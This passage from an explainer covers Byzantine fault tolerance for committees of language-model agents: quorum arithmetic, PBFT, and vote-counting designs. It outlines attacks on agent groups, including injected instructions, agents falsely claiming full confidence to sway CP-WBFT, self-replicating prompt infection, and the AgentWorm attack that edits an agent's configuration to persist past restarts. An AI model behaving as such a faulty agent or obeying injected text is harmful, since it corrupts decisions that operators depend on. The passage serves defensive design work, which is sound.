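# Byzantine fault tolerance for committees of language-model agents: sampling members, counting costs and limiting faulty agents

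## What Byzantine agreement guarantees and why groups of language-model agents borrow it

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on one decision even when some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. A computer with a Byzantine fault may stop, send nonsense, or appear to work while reporting different values to different machines. Researchers at SRI International developed the theory around 1980 for systems that had to keep running when parts broke. Engineers later applied it to file systems and blockchains.

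More recently, researchers have applied the theory to language-model agents, which are programs that call a large language model to produce answers, judgments or actions, often with tools and a memory of earlier work. When several agents must act on one answer while an attacker controls or misleads some of them, their designers face much the same problem as the SRI group. Some designs let a small, randomly drawn committee decide for all the agents, because putting every question to every agent costs too much.

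A group has n agents, of which f are faulty. A faulty agent may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, including by lying. An honest agent follows the procedure but may still be wrong about the question.

### The generals problem

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, considered a set of processors that each hold a private value, such as a clock reading, and exchange messages in pairs. All honest processors had to end up with the same list of values, one for each processor, and the entry for each honest processor had to be its real value. The entry for a faulty processor could be anything, as long as all honest processors recorded the same one.

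Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold this as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors, surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

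The lieutenants can try to catch a treacherous commander by telling each other what they heard, but with three generals this fails. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 must attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 follows his own order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree. Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three, even with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport recalled in a note on this work that people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate a faulty one.

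A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants relays the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true copies of the order and at most one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay truthfully, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. To tolerate f traitors, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members.

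### Safety, liveness and validity

Designers of agreement protocols distinguish safety, which means that honest agents never settle on conflicting decisions, from liveness, which means that they eventually reach a decision. A group can easily guarantee safety alone by never deciding anything, or liveness alone by having each member decide immediately for itself.

Validity means that the decision comes from an allowed set, such as the values that honest agents proposed. It rules out a protocol that always decides "retreat", whatever the generals think. In the story, the condition that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order is a safety condition, and the condition about the loyal commander is a form of validity. Neither condition ensures that the order is good, so if a loyal commander misjudges the enemy, his loyal lieutenants will all carry out the same mistaken order.

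### Why the group needs 3f + 1 members

The traitors in the story gain by relaying false reports. Unforgeable signatures prevent this, and if messages also arrive on time, the group can tolerate more faulty members. On a network like the Internet, the original limit on faulty members holds even with signatures, because nobody can tell whether a silent machine is faulty or slow. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) explains the limit by looking at which machines two sets of replies have in common, and the same reasoning works for votes.

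Call a set of votes that is large enough to make a decision binding a quorum, and let q be its size. Since f agents may never answer, the group has to be able to decide with the votes of the others, so q can be at most n − f. Any two quorums of size q in a group of n share at least 2q − n members. To rule out two conflicting decisions, at least one of the shared members must be honest, because an honest agent does not vote for both. The overlap therefore has to exceed f:

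2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Setting q to its largest possible value, n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which is n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four agents, one of them faulty, a quorum is three votes. Any two quorums share at least two agents, and only one of those can be faulty, so two conflicting decisions can pass only if an honest agent votes for both. With three agents, A, B and a faulty C, no quorum size works. If a quorum is two votes, C can vote with A for one proposal and with B for a contradictory one, and both pass. If a quorum is three votes, C can block every decision by staying silent.

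### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance on four machines

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol on this overlap that stays safe however long the network delays messages. It needs some bound on delays only for liveness. Several machines, called replicas, each run a copy of the same service, for example a file system, and the protocol makes all honest replicas execute the same requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, proposes the order. The others are backups. With replicas 0 to 3, replica 0 as the primary and at most one faulty machine, a client's request goes through three phases:

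1. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the assignment to the three backups.
2. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepts the assignment sends a message to that effect to every other replica. A replica regards the request as prepared once it holds the primary's assignment and matching prepare messages from two backups. A backup counts its own.
3. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells every other replica so. A replica executes the request once it holds three matching commit messages, its own included.

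Each replica then sends its result to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas return it, since at least one of the two must be honest.

On four machines this comes to three pre-prepare messages, up to nine prepare messages and up to twelve commit messages. The last two counts are larger because replicas write to each other in those phases, and a faulty primary shows why this is necessary. Suppose the primary, replica 0, tells replicas 1 and 2 that request A has number 7, but tells replica 3 that request B has number 7. Each message looks valid on its own. The backups detect the conflict when they exchange prepare messages. Replicas 1 and 2 find that their assignments match and prepare A, while replica 3 finds no other backup that supports B and cannot prepare it.

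Replica 0 might then send its commit message for A to replica 1 alone. Replica 1 now holds three commits and executes A, while replica 2 holds two and waits. After a timeout the backups replace the primary, and the new primary first collects records from three of the four replicas. Replicas 1 and 2 both hold the evidence for A, and any three replicas include at least one of them, so A keeps its number. Without the commit phase, replica 1 would have executed A as soon as it had prepared it. It might then have been the only honest replica with that evidence, and a new primary that collected records only from the other three could have given number 7 to a different request.

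Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, sums up the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals." She also explains that sending all votes through the primary would save little traffic, because the primary would have to forward copies of every vote for the other replicas to check, and the extra hop would take time. Traffic therefore grows with the square of the number of replicas. This is tolerable for a handful of machines. For example, Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated one.

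### Why a group of agents needs one decision

Some tasks require a group of agents to reach a single decision. The group may have to approve or refuse an action that is hard to undo, settle a dispute between two agents that report different results, or accept a result on which other agents will build. In an example from *The Honest Quorum Problem*, a preprint by He and Yu (2026), an operator asks to give a read-only service account in a computing cluster write access to live systems, and several agents examine the request and vote on whether to approve it.

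Letting one agent decide costs little, but whoever corrupts that agent controls the outcome. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *MAS-Shield* that defences against attacks on groups of agents face a dilemma, because a single auditor is a single point of failure and a full committee becomes too expensive when the agents interact over many turns. The danger is greatest where strangers can add their own agents. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) argues that malicious agents are likely to become more common as agents move onto open peer-to-peer networks, such as those that pool graphics processors through public blockchains, and that most existing frameworks allow only for unintentional errors.

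Experiments so far suggest that capable agents can't be relied on to agree just by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports hundreds of simulations in which agents exchanged messages in rounds and tried to settle on one number, with no stake in which number won. Agreement was unreliable even without faulty agents and became rarer as groups grew. Most failures were failures of liveness, meaning the agents stalled or ran out of time. Few came from an attacker quietly corrupting the agreed value.

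*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports the same weakness in a setting where, by the 3f + 1 rule, some procedure is guaranteed to work. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. In one set of ten runs per condition, they succeeded seven times with no faulty agents, once with two and three times with four. When ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents made their next ones, all ten runs succeeded with two faulty agents and again with four. These are small samples from a preprint, and the success rate without the filter varied a good deal between sets of runs. The model was also small, with three billion parameters, and the faulty agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Still, the experiment illustrates that the 3f + 1 rule guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and that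 agents merely prompted to agree are not following it.

### Three assumptions that language models strain

Putting the procedure into code is not enough, because replication was designed for machines that all compute the same function. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting gives reliability only if all nonfaulty processors produce the same output. Castro and Liskov likewise require replicas to be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order always give the same results. Two honest agents given the same question may word the same answer differently or reach different answers, and a client that waits for two identical replies may wait forever. Older systems had a smaller version of this problem with operations such as reading a clock. Liskov explains that they solved it by having the primary compute the value and send it to the other replicas. Agent committees can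 similarly vote on one agent's proposed text instead of comparing many texts.

Replication also assumes that faults are few and independent. Castro and Liskov recommended running different implementations on different operating systems, with separate administrators and passwords, so that one attack would not compromise every machine. In their 2002 article they warned that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated, and that it cannot hide a software error that affects every replica at once. Language-model agents are rarely so separate. He and Yu note that agents may share model weights, training data, prompts, sources of retrieved documents, tools and providers. A hundred agents running on one model may therefore be much closer to a single agent than a hundred independent agents would be.

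The third assumption is that agreement is enough. A replicated file system needs its copies to be the same, and the protocol does not need to judge whether a client should have written a particular file. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and that their solution can only make every processor use the same one. They also declined to define a "bad plan", observing that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but much less reassuring when the question has a right answer and the honest voters are split because half of them are mistaken.

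In He and Yu's service account example, every agent authenticates correctly, sees the same evidence, votes once and signs its vote. The quorum still approves a new permission that breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system apart. He and Yu use the term "epistemic fault" for a wrong judgment by a participant that follows the protocol. The usual count of faulty members leaves out such faults because no agent broke the protocol.

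### The steps of one committee decision

A committee of agents keeps the signed votes and the quorum from this older work, but asks only m of the n agents to vote and accepts a proposal when at least τ (tau) of them approve. One decision runs as follows:

1. Propose. One agent, the proposer, submits an answer or an action. Code fixes its exact text together with the evidence, so that the proposer cannot show different versions to different members.
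2. Draw. A lottery picks the m members. Even if fewer than a third of the whole group is faulty, an unlucky or rigged draw can produce a committee in which the faulty members hold the deciding votes.
3. Judge. Each member examines the proposal, usually with a model call of its own, and returns a signed approval or rejection. Epistemic faults enter at this step, and most of the cost does too.
4. Count. Code checks the signatures, discards duplicate votes and votes from agents outside the committee, and compares the number of approvals with τ.
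5. Announce. The outcome goes to the whole group along with the signed votes, so that any agent can repeat the count. If the proposal falls short of τ, the group needs a rule for what happens next: rejection, a fresh draw, or an appeal to a larger committee or a person.

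## Deciding which faults to tolerate and how many

A committee's guarantees cover only the faults its designer planned for. Five machines can keep working when two of them stop responding, but on a network without timing guarantees they cannot tolerate two that send false messages. The designer therefore has to decide which faults to allow for and set a bound, f, on how many agents may have them at the same time.

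### Four kinds of fault in an agent

The mildest fault is silence, when an agent crashes, loses its connection to the model provider or misses a deadline. Ordinary code handles this by setting a time limit, counting a missing vote as no approval and keeping τ low enough for the remaining members to reach it. Signatures and message boards do not help, since a silent agent sends nothing false. Tolerating silence also takes fewer machines than tolerating arbitrary faults. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) notes that Paxos and Viewstamped Replication, which tolerate only crashes, need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f faults, while Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance needs 3f + 1.

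Equivocation means sending different messages to different recipients in the same step, as the treacherous commander did. Signatures do not stop an agent from signing both "approve" and "reject", but anyone who holds both signed messages can prove misconduct. A shared message board, one record that every agent reads, prevents equivocation as long as it shows everyone the same entries. Code then only has to limit each member to one vote. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, distinguish a "malicious" agent, which may lie but tells all its neighbours the same thing, from a "Byzantine" one, which can tell each neighbour something different.

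An injected instruction is text in a document, web page or message that a model obeys although its operator never wrote it. The agent's keys and program may remain intact, so its vote arrives on time, in the right format and with a valid signature, and a board publishes the corrupted vote like any other. Code can limit the damage, for instance by accepting only "approve" or "reject" from a member, but it can't tell whether an attacker dictated a well-formed vote. The agent counts towards f from the moment it obeys the text, even if nobody notices.

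A hostile operator holds the agent's keys and can replace its model or edit its output. The agent may then go silent, equivocate, vote for whatever the operator wants or misreport how it reached its verdict. Signatures keep the operator from voting in another agent's name, and a board keeps the agent from equivocating, but neither prevents a false vote. An operator who runs ten agents adds ten to f, because one person's decision corrupts them all.

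Some recent papers on language-model agents also count honest misjudgements towards f, so their percentages of faulty agents are hard to compare with the classical limits, which exclude such misjudgements.

### What each limit is a limit on

People often quote "one third" or "one half" as though the figure applied to agreement in general. Each limit belongs to a particular problem:

- Byzantine broadcast is the generals' problem, in which one designated agent sends a value to all the others.
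- In Byzantine agreement, every agent starts with a value of its own. All honest agents must settle on the same value, and if they all started with the same one, they must keep it.
- Weak Byzantine agreement asks for less. The decision has to be some agent's starting value only if no agent at all is faulty.
- Replication repeats agreement for a continuing sequence of requests.

The limits also depend on message timing. Synchrony guarantees that every message arrives within a known time, and partial synchrony provides that guarantee only after some unknown moment.

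With synchrony and signatures, broadcast works however many agents are faulty, because honest agents can pass signed orders around until all of them have seen any contradiction. Agreement still requires that fewer than half of the agents be faulty. Suppose half of the agents, group A, start with "approve" and the other half, group B, start with "reject". If the B agents are faulty but behave honestly, the A agents must decide "approve", because every honest agent started with it. Likewise, if the A agents are the faulty ones, the B agents must decide "reject". If nobody is faulty, each group receives the same messages as when the other group was faulty, so A approves, B rejects and agreement fails. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) describes f < n/2 as the optimum for such protocols.

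Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer give this improvement, because the required quorum overlap still takes 3f + 1 agents. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) gives a protocol that tolerates f < n/3 in this setting. *Frugal Byzantine Computing* (2021) restores the limit of one half by letting agents use both messages and shared memory, which works much like a message board. Its protocol never lets honest agents decide differently, however slow the network, and needs timely messages only to finish. However, it solves weak agreement, so it guarantees where the decision came from only if no agent is faulty.

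A trusted counter also raises the limit to one half. All n agents vote on one proposal, and code that everyone trusts collects the votes. The threshold τ must be at least f + 1 so that the faulty agents cannot approve the proposal by themselves, and at most n − f so that they cannot block a proposal that all honest agents support. Both conditions can hold whenever n ≥ 2f + 1, so with five agents, two of them faulty, τ is three. Quorums need not overlap, because a single counter announces a single result. The guarantee assumes that the honest agents vote alike. If one honest agent errs in this example, its vote and the two faulty ones are enough to pass a bad proposal.

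| Problem | Conditions | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast and agreement | Synchrony, no signatures | f < n/3 | *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* |
| Broadcast | Synchrony, signatures | f < n | *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* |
| Agreement | Synchrony, signatures | f < n/2 | *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* |
| Agreement | Partial synchrony, signatures | f < n/3 | *From Few to Many Faults* |
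| Replication, crashes only | Safe under any delay, progress only in timely periods | f < n/2 | *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* |
| Replication, Byzantine faults | Safe under any delay, progress only in timely periods | f < n/3 | *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* |
| Weak agreement | Shared memory; safe under any delay, finishes once delays have a bound | f < n/2 | *Frugal Byzantine Computing* |
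| Approving or refusing one proposal | Trusted counter, honest agents vote alike | f < n/2 | Arithmetic above |

A designer who relies on the one-half limit has to know who runs the counter or the board. If one company runs it, everyone has to trust that company. If several machines replicate the board without timing guarantees, the board tolerates faults in fewer than one third of them. When a committee decides for a larger group, the limit applies to the committee's own members.

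The limit on faulty agents changes again when a task needs less than full agreement. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks in which only k agents need to act together, as when two predators are enough to catch a prey. The aim is for either at least k honest agents to act or none. An agent keeps supporting the action only while it hears from at least k + t supporters, where t is the number of attackers, and a shared random source keeps secret which round is last. Attackers may stay silent, so the action requires at least k + t honest agents. A group of ten could therefore tolerate four attackers, more than a third, when k is two.

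This guarantee is probabilistic because an attacker might guess the last round. The simulations in this conference abstract have at most one attacker among four game-playing agents, so they do not test the higher share. The protocol's robustness score was between 96% and 100% in seven of eight settings and 51.5% in the other.

### Confidence probes and the 85.7% figure

One result seems to leave the one-third and one-half limits far behind. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report correct group answers with six of seven agents faulty, or 85.7%. Zheng and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. Their method, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), works as follows:

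1. Each agent answers the question, and a probe assigns the answer a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one that has a higher confidence than its own.
3. The protocol averages the confidence behind each remaining answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The confidence can come from either of two probes. The prompt-level probe has the model write its confidence as a number next to its answer. The hidden-level probe uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. It averages them over the words of the answer at one chosen layer, compresses the result to 256 values and feeds these to a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is right. For the layers Zheng and colleagues chose, the classifier's predictions were correct about 84% to 85% of the time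 on school mathematics and 93% to 95% on safety questions. This probe needs access to the model's activations, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

Because step 3 averages confidence, a small minority can win. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six agents with 0.6 each.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in six network shapes: complete, star, tree, chain, random and layered. They used ten questions per task, chosen because a stronger model tended to get them right and a weaker one did not. One agent ran the stronger model and six ran the weaker. With the hidden-level probe, the group answered all ten questions correctly in every shape, for both mathematics and safety. With the prompt-level probe, it answered 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

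The six "Byzantine" agents in these tests were the weaker model. They followed the protocol, answered as well as they could and reported their confidence as the prompt asked. All seven agents would count as honest in agreement theory. Many of the six also answered correctly. In the mathematics tests with the prompt-level probe, between 59% and 70% of all agents' first answers were correct, so even if the stronger model never erred, more than half of the weaker agents' first answers must have been right.

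Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions with known answers, whereas the one-third limit concerns agreement. In the chain network with the hidden-level probe, the group's answer was right every time, but only 43% of the agents' final individual answers were, so most differed from the group's. Picking the group's answer requires a trusted counter that sees every agent's answer and confidence.

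The one-third limit assumes the worst case, so a protocol that tolerates f faulty agents must work whatever those agents do. A protocol that handles one fixed kind of mistake may still fail against a deliberate attack. In step 3, for example, a faulty agent can send a wrong answer and claim a confidence of 1.0.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried this attack on CP-WBFT. They grouped one attacking agent with six honest ones and gave them the problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The honest agents started at 60% to 80% accuracy. After six rounds, there was no problem on which most of them had the right answer, in any of three network shapes.

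This attack defeats the prompt-level probe, because the agent supplies its own confidence score. The hidden-level probe ignores what the agent writes about itself, although Lee and colleagues describe CP-WBFT in general as relying on self-reported confidence. Whether the hidden-level probe resists misreporting depends on who runs the models. If a trusted host runs all of them and computes the probe, agents don't report a score and so can't falsify one. If every operator runs its own model, a hostile one can send any score, or the activations of some other answer, and the objection about self-reported confidence applies in full. Even with a trusted host, the probe may not catch answers that an attacker has written to look sound, because its classifier learned to recognise ordinary mistakes and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on such answers.

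### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues propose a method that does without the sender's confidence. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper by Lee and colleagues on its website. In Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent first answers the question and has its own model score that answer between 0 and 1. The agents then repeat four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

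1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours in the network.
2. It scores every answer it receives. The prompt tells its model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and return a number.
3. It considers the answers that scored lower than its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers with their scores, and the model either writes a new answer or keeps the old one.

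F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that any one agent may have. LeBlanc and colleagues call this the F-local model. The whole network may contain more than F faulty agents if they are spread out. Lee and colleagues also count weak models that follow the protocol as faulty, so their F covers honest mistakes as well as attacks.

The filter that helped Anand and Pappas's agents agree on an integer takes its idea from older methods for agreeing on a number. In the version that LeBlanc and colleagues study, each agent discards up to F values above its own and up to F below it, then moves towards an average of the rest. Discarding values is risky in a sparse network, because agents may lose the only information they get from other parts of the network.

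Robustness prevents this. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, show that a network can have many links and still have low robustness. A six-agent version has two triangles, A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3, with links from A1 to B1, A2 to B2 and A3 to B3. An attacker would have to remove three agents to cut it in two, but each agent has only one neighbour in the other triangle, so the network is just 1-robust.

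Suppose the A agents hold the value 10, the B agents hold 20, and F is 1. Each A agent sees a single 20, discards it as extreme and stays at 10. Each B agent discards the single 10 it sees and stays at 20. The agents in the two triangles never agree, although none of them is faulty.

Adding one more link, from A1 to B2, makes this network 2-robust, which is (F + 1)-robust for F = 1. A1 now sees two 20s, can discard only one of them and starts to change its value. However, if A1 is faulty, it can tell the A agents "10" and the B agents "20". A2 then sees only one value above its own, and B2 sees only one below. Each discards that value, and the stalemate returns. If A1 had to post one number on a shared board, it could not cause this stalemate, because any number it posted would leave either A2 or B2 with a value that differed from its own.

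The example shows that (F + 1)-robustness does not guarantee agreement. Zhang and colleagues give (2F + 1)-robustness as a sufficient condition for the numerical filter, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) states that for every F some 2F-robust network fails. Lee and colleagues require only (F + 1)-robustness, and they prove less. After filtering, each agent still has at least one neighbour's answer to read, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Messages from at least one agent can still reach all the others, but the proof does not ensure that this agent is honest. Lee and colleagues do not show that the honest agents end up with the same answer, or with the right one.

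The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Most tests used seven agents, of which four ran a strong model, two ran a weak one and one was an adversary. F was 3, and all the networks were 4-robust. The adversary kept sending answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions, and claimed full confidence when the group used CP-WBFT. The table shows how often a majority of the honest agents held the right answer after six rounds, as a range across the networks.

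| Problems | Strong model | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition-style mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 77–83% | 17–27% |
| MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77–83% | 0% |
| Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament 2025, with three adversaries and no weak agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 10% |

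Self-Anchored Consensus mostly preserved the ability the strong agents already had. On the 100 competition-style problems, their accuracy was 77% to 81% at the start and 77% to 80% at the end. On the tournament problems, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents were right every time before exchanging messages and 93% of the time afterwards, so each would have done better alone. Three of the seven agents in that test (43%) were adversaries. This doesn't contradict the one-third limit, because Lee and colleagues measured accuracy against only one fixed adversary behaviour.

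Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only groups of seven and nine, single-turn answers and one kind of adversary. They also warn that an overconfident weak agent may score correct answers low and discard them. The scoring model reads the neighbour's answer as part of its prompt, so an adversary could also put instructions to the scorer in its answer. Replaying irrelevant answers doesn't test for this attack.

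Committee members should judge the proposal themselves and give no weight to the proposer's stated confidence. They still need to vote, because each agent finishes the method with its own answer.

### Estimating f when a compromise can spread

All of these limits treat f as fixed, but the number of compromised agents can grow from one to many, because an injected text can include an instruction to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (2024) reports tests of such self-replicating text on groups of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only messages from their immediate neighbours than when all agents shared one message history. A single agent that ignores the text breaks the chain when messages are local, but every later agent still reads the text in a shared history.

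This conflicts with the advice on equivocation, because the board that stops an agent from sending different messages to different members also shows injected text to all of them. One way to keep the benefit is to limit the board to votes in a fixed format and to keep other members' free text out of an agent's prompt until it has voted.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the spread of compromise in decentralised networks as logistic, meaning that the number of compromised agents grows almost exponentially until few healthy ones remain. In a committee of 30 agents, at most nine may be faulty under the one-third limit. If each compromised agent converts one other per round while most are still healthy, one compromised agent becomes about two after one round, four after two, seven after three and 13 after four. A monitor that raised the alarm at seven would therefore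 leave less than one round to react before the limit is passed.

Restarting agents shortens the time available to an attacker. Castro and Liskov's replicas restart regularly, so the bound on faults has to hold only within a limited window, not over the system's whole life. For language-model agents, a restart may not be enough. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that uses a message to make an agent edit its own configuration file. The agent's software loads that file at the start of every session, so the edit survives a restart and the agent goes on to infect others. Recovery also has to restore the agent's files and memory from a clean copy.

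Nobody has good figures for how fast a compromise spreads over days or weeks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, although Chu classified the papers alone. Success rates for single attempts are a poor substitute, because the attack in *AgentWorm* retries over several turns of conversation.

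A safer estimate counts agents as faulty together if they use the same document store, memory or message history within one recovery window, because one malicious text can compromise them all. If 12 of the 30 agents draw on one document store, a single poisoned document could push f to 12, past the limit of nine. If no source serves more than four agents, two poisoned documents reach at most eight, provided that the infected agents cannot pass the text on to the rest before the next clean restore. Counting every exposed agent as faulty is pessimistic, since some will ignore the text, but agents that run the same model are likely to all ignore it or all obey it.

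## Deciding what ordinary code does and what the model does

A bound on faulty agents is of little use without a procedure for turning the honest agents' judgements into one decision. The agents can exchange messages until they agree, or ordinary code can count their votes while the models only judge the content. The two experiments in which agents had to settle on one number tested the first method, on a task that requires no judgement.

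### Agreement by conversation

In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each round had three steps:

1. The model reads a summary of the previous round and writes a number, a public justification and some private notes.
2. The simulator sends the number and the justification to all the other agents.
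3. The model reads everyone's new numbers and votes to stop or to continue.

The game ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. A run counted as a valid consensus only if all honest agents held the same number at the end and one of them had started with it.

The table shows how often groups without any faulty agent succeeded.

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid consensus |
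|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without that warning | 75.4% |

The Qwen3-14B groups also converged in half the time without the warning. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as omitting any reference to malicious agents. However, the version they print tells the agents that everyone is honest and that they should trust each other, so some of the difference may come from this reassurance.

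None of these runs needed a model to reach agreement. The simulator delivered every message on time and showed every agent the same numbers, so agents that adopted the lowest number announced in the first round would always have agreed after one exchange. A group of 16 agents that ran to the deadline made 1,600 model calls, two per agent in each of 50 rounds, without reaching a decision.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one faulty agent made the success rate collapse, mostly through timeouts.

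The stopping rule helps explain the timeouts. With one faulty agent among nine, six stop votes ended the game, so it could end even if two of the eight honest agents didn't vote to stop. With three faulty agents among eleven, or four among twelve, ending the game took eight stop votes. If the faulty agents kept voting to continue, as their prompt recommended, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. Without knowing which agents were honest, each also had to judge whether the honest ones had reached consensus. Code would only have to check whether enough agents had announced the same number.

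The small share of invalid values may partly reflect the attackers' prompt, which told them to keep the honest agents from agreeing and counted a run without a decision as a win. An attacker who wanted the group to choose a particular number might cause fewer delays and more corrupted decisions, but Berdoz and colleagues tested only one attack strategy.

The evidence is also narrow in other ways. Both models come from one family, and the simulator kept faulty agents from equivocating, forging messages or suppressing them, so real attackers would have more options. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs without faulty agents, but 25 runs for each combination of three group sizes, two models and two prompts come to 300. With 25 runs, a measured success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 41% and 77%.

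### A fixed filter inside the conversation

Anand and Pappas kept the conversation and added one fixed rule. Their honest agents ran on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and saw only the numbers from the previous round. Each run lasted a set number of rounds, with no vote to stop, and succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number, whoever had proposed it.

With fifteen honest agents, the 3f + 1 rule allows up to seven faulty ones, because the total of 22 is 3 × 7 + 1. But the success rate fell steadily as Anand and Pappas added faulty agents, and runs failed well before that limit. With six faulty agents, more rounds did not help, and none of ten runs succeeded after 10, 20 or 30. The model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, did affect the result. With two faulty agents, eight of ten runs succeeded at a temperature of 0.3 and none at 0.7.

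The filter made up for this by removing the f lowest and the f highest numbers before they reach the model. At a temperature of 0.7, the unfiltered groups had failed every time. With the filter, all ten runs succeeded with two faulty agents, and nine of ten succeeded with four.

The filter helped even when no agent was faulty, raising the success rate from six of ten runs to all ten. Anand and Pappas had set it to remove six numbers from each end, as a cautious designer might who does not know the true number of attackers. This setting leaves at most three of the fifteen numbers. In a fully connected network, every agent keeps nearly the same ones, so the models have little to disagree about.

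The filter added little on a network where agents heard from only some of the others. Conversation alone often succeeded there as long as no more than four agents were faulty, the most this network could tolerate.

Anand and Pappas did not tell the attackers about the filter. They point out that an attacker who proposed numbers inside the honest agents' range could get past it. The filter also works only on answers that code can sort from lowest to highest, which written plans are not. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and other structured decisions to future work.

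### Would stronger models manage without code?

Both experiments used models far weaker than the best available in late 2026. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that capability matters a great deal in this game, so larger models may do much better.

There is little direct evidence on this. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash form shared conventions. To check whether the results depended on that model, the experimenters took 240 decisions from rounds 100 to 200, when consensus was still fairly low, and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o mini did so in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The check doesn't show whether a group of either model would have reached consensus sooner, and neither was a frontier model.

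Even if a group of strong models agreed in 99 of 100 runs, there would still be a case for counting votes in code, because that result would cover only the attacks tested. A counter with the right threshold gives the same protection against every possible pattern of votes from up to f faulty members, and anyone can repeat its count.

Unlike vote counting, conversation lets an agent that spots an error explain it to the others. Experiments that use a game with no right answer cannot measure this benefit. A committee can keep part of it by having members attach reasons to their votes. The code ignores the reasons when it counts the votes, but whoever reviews a later appeal can read them.

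### The two parts of an agent in DMAS-Guard

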